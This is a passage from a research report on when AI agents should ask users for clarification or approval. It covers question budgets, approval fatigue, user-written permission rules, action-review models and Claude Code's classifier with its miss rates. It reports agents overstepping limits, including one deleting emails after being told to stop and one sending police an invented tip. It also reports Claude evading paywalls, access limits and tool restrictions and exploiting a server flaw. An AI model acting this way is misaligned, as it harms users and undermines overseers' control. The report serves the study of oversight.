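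Whether to carry on depends on how much work the agent might have to undo. Suppose it can do *u* minutes of useful work while it waits. There is a probability *r* that the reply will make this work useless, in which case undoing it takes *k* minutes. Carrying on is better when (1 − *r*) × *u* > *r* × *k*, or

*r* < *u*/(*u* + *k*).

If the agent spends 20 minutes preparing changes to related systems on a copy, and discarding them takes 5 minutes, it should continue unless the chance of rejection is above 80%. If it instead spends the 20 minutes starting to delete accounts, and a mistake takes 600 minutes to repair, it should continue only if the chance of rejection is below about 3%.

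*Sherlock* (2025) describes a system in which programs check the work of AI agents and later steps can begin before the checks finish. This shortened running time by up to 48.7% compared with waiting for each check. A person usually takes longer to reply than a program, so an agent that keeps working while it waits for a person could save more time, but it would also do more work that depends on a result the person might reject.

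The coding tool Cursor already uses non-blocking questions. According to a copy of its documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026), the agent keeps reading files, making edits and running commands while it waits, and uses the answer as soon as it arrives. Cursor also saves snapshots of the code, which it calls "checkpoints", though this report uses the word differently. A snapshot makes an unwanted edit easy to reverse, but it won't restore a customer database that a command has changed.

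*Nexus* (2026) describes software for running agents across different devices. The software holds any action that needs the user's approval until the user gives it. The paper also warns that when an agent stops waiting for a remote action, the action may still be running. An agent that starts a deletion before getting approval, planning to cancel if the user objects, could therefore be too late to stop it.

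Like ChatGPT's agent, Cursor's agent may sometimes continue without a reply. In a post on Cursor's forum, *Agent bypassed a question screen and began modifying files*, a user says they left the agent's question unanswered during a phone call. About 10 minutes later, the question was still on the screen, but the agent was changing files, apparently following the option it had recommended. This is one person's account and may describe a bug.

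*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a rejection may arrive after other work already depends on the result. This can happen even when the agent waits for the reply before deleting anything. The agent also shouldn't change the list after sending it. If it adds 50 accounts while the employee is reading, the employee's approval doesn't cover them.

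## Limiting how often agents ask and judging what they ask

An agent applies an ask threshold to one question at a time, so over a long job it could ask 20 questions that each seemed worthwhile and still make it impossible for an employee to follow a meeting. Capping the number of questions would limit the interruptions, but a cap treats all questions as equally burdensome.

Suppose two agents each ask one question during the deletion job. One asks whether "inactive" means no login for a year or no purchase for a year. The other asks which database table stores the login dates, which it could have found by listing the tables. Both asked the same number of questions, but the second agent gave the employee unnecessary work and still doesn't know what "inactive" means.

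### Pricing each question

Zhang and colleagues measure how often an agent asks separately from how well it asks. An **interruption budget** of *N* lets the agent send at most *N* optional requests during a task. Requests that the rules require, such as asking for proof of a customer's identity or for consent before a major change, don't count unless the same message also asks for something optional. Once the budget runs out, the system refuses further optional requests and tells the agent to use its best judgement.

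The **attention cost** of a session adds up a price for each optional request:

attention cost = Σ [1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)].

A language model judge assigns both scores. The readability score *r* runs from 0 to 20 and reflects how easily the user can understand and answer the message. The value score *v* runs from 0 to 10 and is high only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it and the user can provide it. The judge sees the conversation up to the question but not the reply. Each request counts as 1 unit, plus up to 1 more for being hard to read and up to 1 more for being avoidable.

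With invented scores, the two questions from the deletion job would come out like this:

| Question | *r* | *v* | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does 'inactive' mean no login for a year, or no purchase for a year?" | 18 | 9 | 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 |
| "Which table stores the login dates?" | 16 | 1 | 1 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 |

These units don't measure time. A needless question may take no longer to answer than a good one, and a question's attention cost is the same whether the employee is idle or presenting a budget. The ask threshold treats the burden of asking and the benefit of the answer separately, while attention cost is higher for questions that bring little benefit. The higher cost makes sense only if people find needless questions more tiring in themselves.

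The value of an agent's questions seems to affect how tiring people find a conversation, even when the number of questions is the same. The 75% agreement reported earlier for conversations with equal numbers of questions came from two professional annotators who read 60 pairs. The value score alone predicted which conversation they found more tiring 74% of the time. The readability score was right only 57% of the time, about the same as counting the words in the questions, but the conversations in each pair differed little in readability, so the study could easily have missed an effect. The study also included only pairs whose attention costs differed by at least half a unit, and agreement would probably be lower for closer pairs.

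The annotators compared another 60 pairs in which one agent had asked more often than the other. They found the larger set of questions more burdensome 91% of the time, but they found that conversation more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time. So even when the counts differed, the number of questions was a poor guide to how tiring the whole conversation was.

### What a budget saves and what it loses

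Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 382 customer-service tasks, such as changing airline bookings and retail orders, fixing phone problems, and shopping in a simulated online store. The models ranged from the older GPT-4.1 to GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6. A simulated user began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Budget | Attention cost saved | Task score | Share of total score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
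|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| 1 question | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| No questions | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |

Agents limited to one question keep 86% of the score, but agents that never ask keep 72%, because many of the tasks, or parts of them, don't depend on anything the user is holding back. The last column counts only the gain from asking questions, and the one-question limit cut that gain in half. To judge how much the loss matters to the user, the total score is a better guide than the share of the gain, since the user may not mind losing half of a small improvement.

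The first question an agent may ask is worth much more than later ones. Allowing one question instead of none gained 5.8 points per unit of attention. Raising the limit to two gained about 3.3 points per unit, raising it to three about 1.7, and removing it 1.8. A user who would give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention is therefore better off with a limit of three questions than with no limit.

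The results varied widely between tasks. In the online store, a limit of one question kept 93% of the gain, because agents could ask about size, colour and price in a single message. In the other three areas, the same limit kept only 20% to 35%. A limit of three even increased the demand on users' attention in the store by 10%, because telling the agents they had three questions seems to have encouraged some to use them.

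Since the budget counts messages, an agent can also get round it by putting more questions in each message. The share of optional messages containing more than one question rose from 52% with no limit to 64% with a budget of one. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that budgets reduced the number of individual questions by 32% to 68%.

The exemption for required requests matters more. Agents sent more of these than optional ones, about 3.4 per session compared with 2.8 when there was no limit. If each required request also counts as one unit, budgets cut the total by 17% to 38% instead of 36% to 73%. Similarly, a budget on optional questions would leave most interruptions in place for a coding agent that must ask permission for every command.

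### Instructions and estimates in place of a cap

A gentler approach is to tell the agent that questions take up the user's time and that it should ask only when it can't otherwise proceed. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by 16% and lowered the score by 2.4 points. The three-question budget lowered the score by 2.8 points but saved more than twice as much attention. Instructions can have a larger effect. In LHAW, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer than half as many questions when told the user was a busy executive, but the comparison was with an opposite instruction, not with no instruction.

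Zhang and colleagues also tried a gate adapted from Dong and colleagues' value-of-information procedure. The gate allowed a clarification question if the answer was expected to raise the probability of the model's leading guess about what the user wanted by at least 0.27 on average. It increased attention cost by 4% and lowered the score by 2 points.

One reason is that the gate blocked few questions. In a sample of its decisions, 82% of the best available questions passed. Confirmations and suggestions bypassed the gate, and in most of the tasks a draft that failed twice was sent anyway. But a stricter gate combined with a budget also did badly. In tests with three GPT models, this combination led to about as many questions as the budget alone but scored 4.6 points lower for the same demand on the user's attention, because it selected worse questions.

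The original procedure did much better in its own tests, but it also accounted for the value of a right or wrong action. The gate dropped that step and estimated only how much an answer would reduce the model's uncertainty, so it could favour a question that settled a large uncertainty about something unimportant. Among the questions it approved, its estimates had no correlation with the judge's value scores. The failure is therefore evidence against a gate that ignores the stakes, but it provides little evidence about the full calculation.

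### Some models ask much better than others

A model's efficiency is what it gains from asking divided by the amount of the user's attention its questions take up. The table orders the models by their efficiency when they had no limit on asking.

| Model | Score without asking | Score with no limit | Attention cost | Points gained per unit | With a budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.5 | 74.4 | 2.95 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
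| Grok 4.6 | 36.3 | 66.0 | 4.08 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.4 | 46.1 | 4.49 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.5 | 53.4 | 4.29 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.0 | 29.1 | 1.82 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.4 | 57.0 | 7.75 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0 | 48.9 | 6.72 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.7 | 20.2 | 3.31 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

On the phone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Models that are good at the tasks don't always ask good questions. Grok 4.3 had the second-best score without asking questions but ranked sixth in efficiency.

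A cap therefore suits some models better than others. It made GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 more efficient, but it removed most of the small benefit that Llama 3.3 got from its questions while saving little of the user's attention. If a unit of attention is worth three points, the best cap is three questions for GPT-6 Astra, two for Grok 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, and one for the other five models. GPT-6 Astra gets the highest cap, even though it needs to ask the least, because its questions are the most worth answering.

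The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the readability of questions from OpenAI's models somewhat higher than the human annotators did, so small differences between companies could be due to this bias. The bias can't explain the gap between the top two models and the rest, because the gap is too wide and one of the two isn't OpenAI's.

### Keeping a record of the user's answers

A budget limits the number of questions but doesn't help the agent choose them. Many needless questions are about things the user has already said. As a task gets longer, an early answer can drop out of the part of the conversation the model can still use, so the agent asks again.

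Zhang and colleagues added a review step to deal with this. Before the agent asks an optional question, a second call to the same model approves, rewrites or blocks it. The reviewer works from a two-part record. One part holds the user's replies word for word, and the model can add to it but not edit it. The other summarizes progress and what the agent's tools have found, and the model can revise it. Keeping them separate is meant to stop the agent from treating a fact it looked up as something the user wants. For example, the agent shouldn't assume that a customer wants to exchange for a larger size just because the shop has one in stock.

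With the same budgets, the review reduced attention cost by a further 13% and lowered the score by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge had rated 4 or below for value, but only 5% of those rated 8 or above. With a second judge, Grok 4.6, the improvement in the value of the questions was smaller and uncertain, though this judge also agreed less with people. The 11% drop in the number of requests doesn't depend on any judge.

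Without the record, the reviewer removed good and bad questions alike, and the agent scored lower than it would have with a plain budget of equal cost. In GPT-6 Astra's phone-support sessions, for example, the rate of repeated questions about the customer's phone line was 36% without a record. Letting the reviewer reread more of the recent conversation lowered the rate to 18%, and the record lowered it to 1%. The record added about two model calls and 8 seconds per session, which is negligible compared with an interruption.

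In programming, an agent can test whether a question is worth asking by running code. *CONTRA* takes two plausible answers to each candidate question, writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. If no input reliably produces different outputs for the two answers, it drops the question. It also drops questions that the instructions already answer. With GPT-5-mini and a limit of five questions, removing this second filter reduced precision from 36% to 26% and slightly lowered recall, presumably because needless questions took up some of the five places. Removing the test runs reduced precision to 28% but raised recall from 35% to 39%, so the runs had been discarding some questions that mattered.

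### The questions an agent never asks

Like LHAW's improvement per question, question value covers only the questions the agent asked, so it misses the gaps the agent never asked about. *CONTRA* reports that when GPT-5.5 decided for itself when to ask, 59% of its questions addressed a real gap, but they covered only 15% of the gaps. Ask-F1 combines precision with recall for this reason, and question value also needs to be paired with recall.

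In the simulated store, Zhang and colleagues could measure recall because they knew which requirements each shopper had held back, an average of 7.1. With no limit on questions, the agents learned only 31% of them. Budgets lowered this to 28%, and the review step lowered it to 23%. Part of the drop with the review step came from asking fewer questions, but recall was still 2.9 points lower when the number of questions was the same.

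The reviewer had been blocking good questions. For example, it often treated a shopper's waist size as known when the product page only listed the available sizes. The researchers then allowed it to block a question only if it could cite the user's earlier answer, name a tool that would return the answer or explain why no answer would change what the agent did. In a test with three GPT models, recall rose from 28% to 33% and the score rose by 5.2 points. Average question value fell by 0.8, so the change would have looked harmful by that measure alone.

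The new rule may not suit other work. In development runs, it appeared to lower scores on the retail tasks, where a customer's order history contains the answers to many questions. The researchers therefore used it only in the store.

### Remembering the user from one job to the next

If the employee explained last month what "inactive" means, a good assistant wouldn't ask again. Most tests can't reward an agent for remembering. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) criticizes the field for developing and testing coding agents on isolated tasks, which gives them no reason to learn about a particular user. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of coding agents and found that five, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, treat each task as new. Five others, which are intended for everyday interactive use and include Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, keep some memory between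 sessions.

*Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether past sessions reduce a model's need to ask questions. The researchers created simulated users who were each vague in a consistent way. One user might say "normalize" and always mean converting values to z-scores rather than scaling them to a range from 0 to 1. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote short programs for these users, with and without the transcripts of five earlier sessions.

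The share of tasks that the models solved in their first reply, without asking anything, rose from 13% to 29% on average. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the most, from 24% to 60%. The share solved within eight turns rose by only 6.8 points, so the history mainly saved the user's time.

Some of this was unrelated to knowing the user. As a control, Xu and colleagues gave three of the models the same number of sessions from other people. They also tried a check in which a model first decides whether the history settles the question and, if it does, identifies the most useful session. The table shows how often each model succeeded in its first reply.

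| History supplied | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 15% | 19% |
| Other users' sessions | 29% | 16% | 35% |
| The same user's sessions | 31% | 18% | 47% |
| The same user's sessions, with the check | 44% | 18% | 51% |

For GPT-5.5, another user's sessions were nearly as useful as the user's own. The model had been asking questions before almost every task, and any set of examples may have been enough to make it try an answer first. GLM-5.2, by contrast, did learn something about the individual user. Two general-purpose memory tools, mem0 and A-mem, did worse than pasting in the full transcripts. Xu and colleagues suggest that these tools store facts about a user but not how the user's vague requests turned out.

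Real people are less consistent than these simulated users, whose habits never changed. Suppose the employee defined "inactive" as "no login" last month when choosing whom to leave out of a newsletter. The employee is then more likely to mean "no login" this time, but may want a different rule for deleting accounts. An agent that remembers the earlier definition could still ask a question the employee can answer in a second or two: "Last month 'inactive' meant no login. Should I use that for the deletion too?"

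### From customer service to long coding tasks

Nobody has shown that these savings carry over to coding tasks of 50 or 100 steps. The closest evidence from Zhang and colleagues is a research test in which five models could take up to 100 actions to find an answer, while the simulated user held between 2 and 20 clues. Limits of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16% and lowered the score by 3.1 points. If a unit of attention is valued at three points, users would have been no better off than with unlimited questions. A limit prevents fewer wasted questions when the user holds many separate pieces of information that the agent needs.

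Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, trained a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write short functions while keeping its average number of questions per task within a limit. With a limit of 0.75, the model asked slightly less often than before training, and its programs passed 6 to 7 percentage points more of the tests. Limits above one question brought no further gain, and limits of 0.25 or less made the model worse than before training. The training also improved the model's programming, so only part of the gain comes from asking better questions. Writing a single function also leaves little time for new questions to arise.

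Two newer tests cover longer coding sessions, but neither measures whether a question was worth asking. *UserSWE* (2026) gives the agent a limited number of turns and counts a reply without code changes as half a turn, so a question uses up less of the total than a failed attempt. *SWE-Together* (2026) counts how often the user has to correct the agent, but it includes few ambiguous tasks.

A fixed limit on questions is also harder to use well in a long task. In customer service, most of what the agent needs to know comes up within a few exchanges. In the deletion job, an agent allowed two questions could use both by step 12, on the meaning of "inactive" and the contents of the report, and then discover at step 30 that some of the inactive customers have unpaid invoices. The rule in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would then block the agent's most important question.

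## Matching check-ins to the stakes

A cap counts questions and ignores what depends on the answers. An agent should ask more readily when more is at stake.

### What the stakes consist of

The stakes of an action depend on how much harm it could do, whether anyone can undo that harm, who suffers it, and whether the user authorized the action. The deletion at step 40 and the choice of report format differ on all four.

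| | Deleting the accounts | Choosing the report's format |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | Staff spend 600 minutes rebuilding records | Someone spends a minute converting a file |
| Reversibility | Permanent without a backup | Easy to undo |
| Who suffers it | Customers and other staff | The employee |
| Authorization | The employee asked for a deletion, but the agent chose what "inactive" means | The employee left the choice open |

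*L*, the loss from a wrong guess, depends on how large the harm is and how easily it can be undone. The employee may not think of harm to other people, but *L* should include it too, because someone like a customer whose account is deleted had no say in how carefully anyone checked the list.

Authorization is harder to fit into *L*. Suppose the agent finds a colleague's administrator password in a file. Even if it is 99% sure that the employee would let it use the password, and the expected loss is tiny, it still doesn't have the employee's permission, and the employee may have no right to give it.

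Confidence alone is therefore a poor trigger for a check-in. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that the employee wants a spreadsheet and 95% sure that it has the right accounts to delete. Guessing loses an average of 0.4 minutes on the format and 30 minutes on the deletion, so if a question takes 5 minutes, the agent should ask only about the deletion. A single confidence cutoff can't produce that result, because it would have to be no higher than 60% to skip the format question and above 95% to prompt the deletion question. The ask threshold works here because it rises with *L*, but somebody still has to tell the agent which actions have a large *L* and which ones the user has authorized.

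### Fixed lists of actions

The simplest way to match check-ins to the stakes is to list the kinds of action that always need approval. With ChatGPT's agent, for example, the user must approve purchases and emails, type passwords personally, and stay on the page while the agent uses a sensitive site such as a bank.

A fixed list of actions that require approval is predictable, and ordinary software can enforce it without estimating the agent's confidence. But it doesn't account for context. A rule that every purchase needs approval applies equally to a $3 purchase and a $3,000 one, and a rule about deletions applies equally to a temporary file and a customer database.

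A list can also have gaps. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out small tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model came to a page about an unsolved killing and sent the police an invented tip, which ended up as spam and never reached investigators. A false tip might count as destructive, but deciding that takes the kind of judgement a list is meant to avoid.

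### Approval fatigue

Making the list longer to close the gaps produces more requests, and people who get too many may stop reading what they approve. This is known as **approval fatigue**. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives it as a reason for reducing requests, and reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of approval requests.

A 93% acceptance rate doesn't show that users have stopped paying attention. If seven in every 100 requests were bad, a user who caught all seven would accept 93%, and so would a user who refused seven at random, but the second user would on average catch fewer than one of the bad ones. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were bad. The study of hidden coding mistakes described earlier had that information, but its evidence that vigilance fades came from only six people.

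Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how a reviewer's fatigue would affect an approval rule, using 125 actions by coding agents. Of these, 83 needed a person's approval or should never have run. A language model gave each action a risk score, and a simulated person reviewed every action that scored above a cutoff. The reviewer made no mistakes for the first 10, 25 or 50 requests. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action fell by 2 percentage points with each request until it reached 20%.

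| Requests before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, asking about everything was less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds of the actions. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and the curve nearly guarantees this result. If each request makes the person worse at judging all later ones, requests about harmless actions must eventually do more harm than good, provided the risk scores can identify some of those actions.

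The simulated person also never recovers from fatigue. Real users may recover between requests, and someone who gets five a day might never tire. If the simulated person could have handled 125 requests before tiring, asking about everything would have been safest. The percentages therefore don't show how often a real agent should ask. But they do give a reason to count the harm that a needless approval request does to later ones by tiring the user, which the ask threshold leaves out.

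### Rules that users write in advance

Users could avoid some check-ins by setting rules beforehand, such as "never delete anything" or "ask before spending money". These rules have to restrict what the agent is able to do, because instructions alone may not be enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting emails from the researcher's inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to.

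Yan's preregistered study tested whether enforced rules protect people better. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions.

One group approved or refused every action. For another group, Claude Sonnet 5 had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowing eight and sending ten to the participant. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

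| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests for overreach that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action, a reliable difference. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that gap was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. More than half of the rule-writing group joined after random assignment had ended, but this probably didn't cause the result, because the gaps were larger (25 and 19 points) among participants who joined earlier.

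The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions without interfering with any required one, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" instead. That was reasonable, since they didn't know what would come up that day.

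It is less clear why this group approved so many of the requests it received. Some people who would have refused had presumably chosen "never", so they received no request. But this can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of all overreach actions, including those without a request, went ahead in this group, compared with 40% and 46% in the others. Perhaps people felt that their rules had already protected them, but we can't tell from the study.

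Participants often approved actions they had earlier said they didn't want, though the money involved wasn't real. In the rule-writing group, the agent asked about 56 overreach actions that participants had said beforehand it should never take, and they approved 24. Not every approval was a mistake. Most people in all three groups let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many users would welcome.

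Asking about the right actions isn't enough. In the group with the model, the model asked participants about all seven overreach actions, and they approved 46% of them. A request might work better if it pointed out that the user never asked for the action, though the study didn't test this.

Rules in everyday language also need to be connected to an agent's tools. Yan built a program in which Claude Sonnet 5 reads each tool's description and decides whether the tool can delete, spend and so on. In a test separate from the study of people, a "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. The program classifies tools by what they can do, not by what a particular command will do, so it can't distinguish deleting a temporary file from deleting a customer's record.

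### A model that judges each action

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) present *Safety Sentry*, a small model that reviews each action just before an agent takes it. They criticize earlier systems for sorting actions only into safe and unsafe, which groups actions that nobody should take with those that need the user's agreement. Their model uses the task, the steps so far, the proposed action and any stored preferences to choose *execute*, *ask* or *refuse*.

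The agent should ask if a safety-critical detail is missing, the target is ambiguous, it hasn't checked something it assumes, or it isn't clear that the user has the authority to approve the action. It should also ask before a single irreversible action with a large effect, even if the user has apparently authorized it. This last rule applies however confident the agent is, so it would cover the account deletion at 95% or 99% confidence. The agent should refuse, rather than ask, when the action is something like stealing credentials or destroying audit records.

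Chen and colleagues trained the model on 7,767 examples and tested it on 1,436. About half the examples came from agents working in real office software, such as a ticketing system and a password manager, filled with invented data. The rest came from existing benchmarks. The *over-ask rate* is the share of actions that should have run but led to a question. The *under-ask rate* is the share that needed a question but ran without one.

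| Model | Correct decisions | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 8.7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% |

The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was trained on thousands of examples labelled under the same scheme as the test, while the other models had only instructions. On an email service that Chen and colleagues kept out of training, its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank from 18 percentage points to 4.5, or nine actions out of 198. On that service, Safety Sentry skipped necessary check-ins less often than Opus (7.7% against 20.5%) but made unnecessary ones more often (16.5% against 11.5%). Newer models now exist and may need less help.

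A company can adjust how readily Safety Sentry asks without retraining it. Let *p*(E) and *p*(A) be the probabilities the model gives to executing and asking. If refusal isn't the most likely choice, the action runs when

*p*(E) / (*p*(E) + *p*(A)) ≥ *τ*,

and otherwise the user gets a question. With *p*(E) = 0.54 and *p*(A) = 0.36, the ratio is 0.6, so the action would run at *τ* = 0.5 and lead to a question at *τ* = 0.7.

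Chen and colleagues report a *τ* of 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for the ticketing system. They chose the values that minimized the sum of the over-ask and under-ask rates, which treats needless and missed questions as equally bad. A wrong action in a password manager can do far more harm than an unnecessary question, so a company that weighed the two errors by their consequences would probably set a higher *τ* for that tool.

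A user's stored preferences can change whether an agent should check in. A cautious user may want to approve a routine edit that another user has already cleared. On pairs of examples where adding a preference reversed the correct decision, Safety Sentry was right 88.4% of the time without the preference and 87.0% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. In a separate test, contradictory or outdated preferences lowered Safety Sentry's accuracy from 87% to 81%, so relying on an old permission for a permanent deletion is risky.

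Each review took 1.57 seconds, so reviewing all 60 steps of the deletion job would add about a minute and a half. The employee wouldn't notice unless the model asked a question.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode combines a fixed list, rules set by the user and a model that evaluates individual actions. It sorts actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
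| 1 | Reading and searching files, planning, and anything the user has chosen to always allow | Run at once |
| 2 | Editing files inside the project | Run at once, because the user can review the changes through version control |
| 3 | Running commands, fetching web pages, using outside services, changing files elsewhere | Go to a classifier |

People who are tired of approving commands often set a rule that allows every command, which would let the most dangerous actions bypass the classifier. Auto mode therefore suspends such blanket rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

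The classifier, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name. Auto mode would block that because the job might have belonged to someone else. The deletion at step 40 has a similar problem, because the agent chose the definition that determines which customers are deleted.

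The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful. A second stage reasons about what the first stage blocked and allows some of it.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Staged data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
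| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the amount of real overreach missed. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may miss more often.

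In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change worth its side effects. It recommends auto mode as a replacement for running agents without approvals, but not for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

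When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. The user hears about the blocks only after three in a row or 20 in total, when the agent stops and checks in with them. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the program ends instead.

False alarms alone should rarely trigger this rule. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take an average of 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 false alarms, although three in a row could come sooner if it keeps retrying something similar. The rule mostly interrupts the user when an agent keeps trying things it shouldn't.

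But the rule counts every block the same, whether the agent was trying to delete 2,300 accounts or make a web request. After one block, the agent might mark the accounts as closed instead and finish, leaving the employee to discover later that nothing was deleted. That does less harm than deleting the wrong customers' accounts, but it leaves the job undone when the employee could have settled the matter in a few seconds. Safety Sentry's separate "ask" decision suits this case better. Irreversible actions are a small share of what agents do in practice, so asking about each important one would add few interruptions.

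### When an agent can safely ask less

If the employee approves the same kind of deletion every month, the agent should eventually be able to stop asking. But it can't use trial and error to learn whether that is safe, because one wrong deletion may be permanent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem mathematically, using "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error.

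In their model, an agent faces a series of *T* situations. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let *μ*(*t*) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step *t*, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through the whole series is

*μ*(1) × *μ*(2) × … × *μ*(*T*).

Small risks compound over many steps. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 94% chance of getting through 60 steps without a catastrophe, but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000. A low average risk per step is therefore not enough. Plaut and colleagues require that the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's approach zero as the number of steps grows.

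The agent learns only from what the mentor does and never finds out how close it came to disaster. To apply what it learns, it has to assume that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one.

Their first result is that, in general, an agent that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of situations is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The mentor's decisions may follow a pattern too complicated to learn, so the agent could go wrong in each new situation.

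The positive result applies when the mentor's way of deciding comes from a known set of policies simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, where mistakes are recoverable. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give a method for which both the extra risk and the share of situations that need a question approach zero, so the agent asks less and less often, though it may never stop entirely.

These guarantees describe what happens over an unlimited number of decisions, so they don't determine how many questions an agent needs to ask during a 60-step job. They also apply only if the mentor always answers, and they ensure only that the agent will be nearly as safe as that mentor. If the employee acting as mentor would approve a bad list, the agent can't learn from them to reject it.

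The theory does suggest that an agent has better reason to ask when a case is unlike any the user has already decided than when its confidence is low. If the employee has approved deleting 20 accounts with no logins and no payments, the agent can infer a lot about a 21st such account but little about a customer who never logs in yet pays every month. Choosing how to measure similarity is the hard part, because two cases that look alike can differ greatly in how much harm a mistake would do.

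Yan proposes that if a user keeps approving messages to one person, the software could offer a permission rule that allows messages to that person, while still asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, the software could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

### Working around a barrier

An agent sometimes gets a clear sign that it should ask the user, such as a page that requires payment, a failed login or a safety check that blocks a command. Each of these may mean that the agent isn't authorized to continue, but an agent that sees only a technical problem will try to work around it.

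Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases of this kind. Claude got around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its web-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed earlier.

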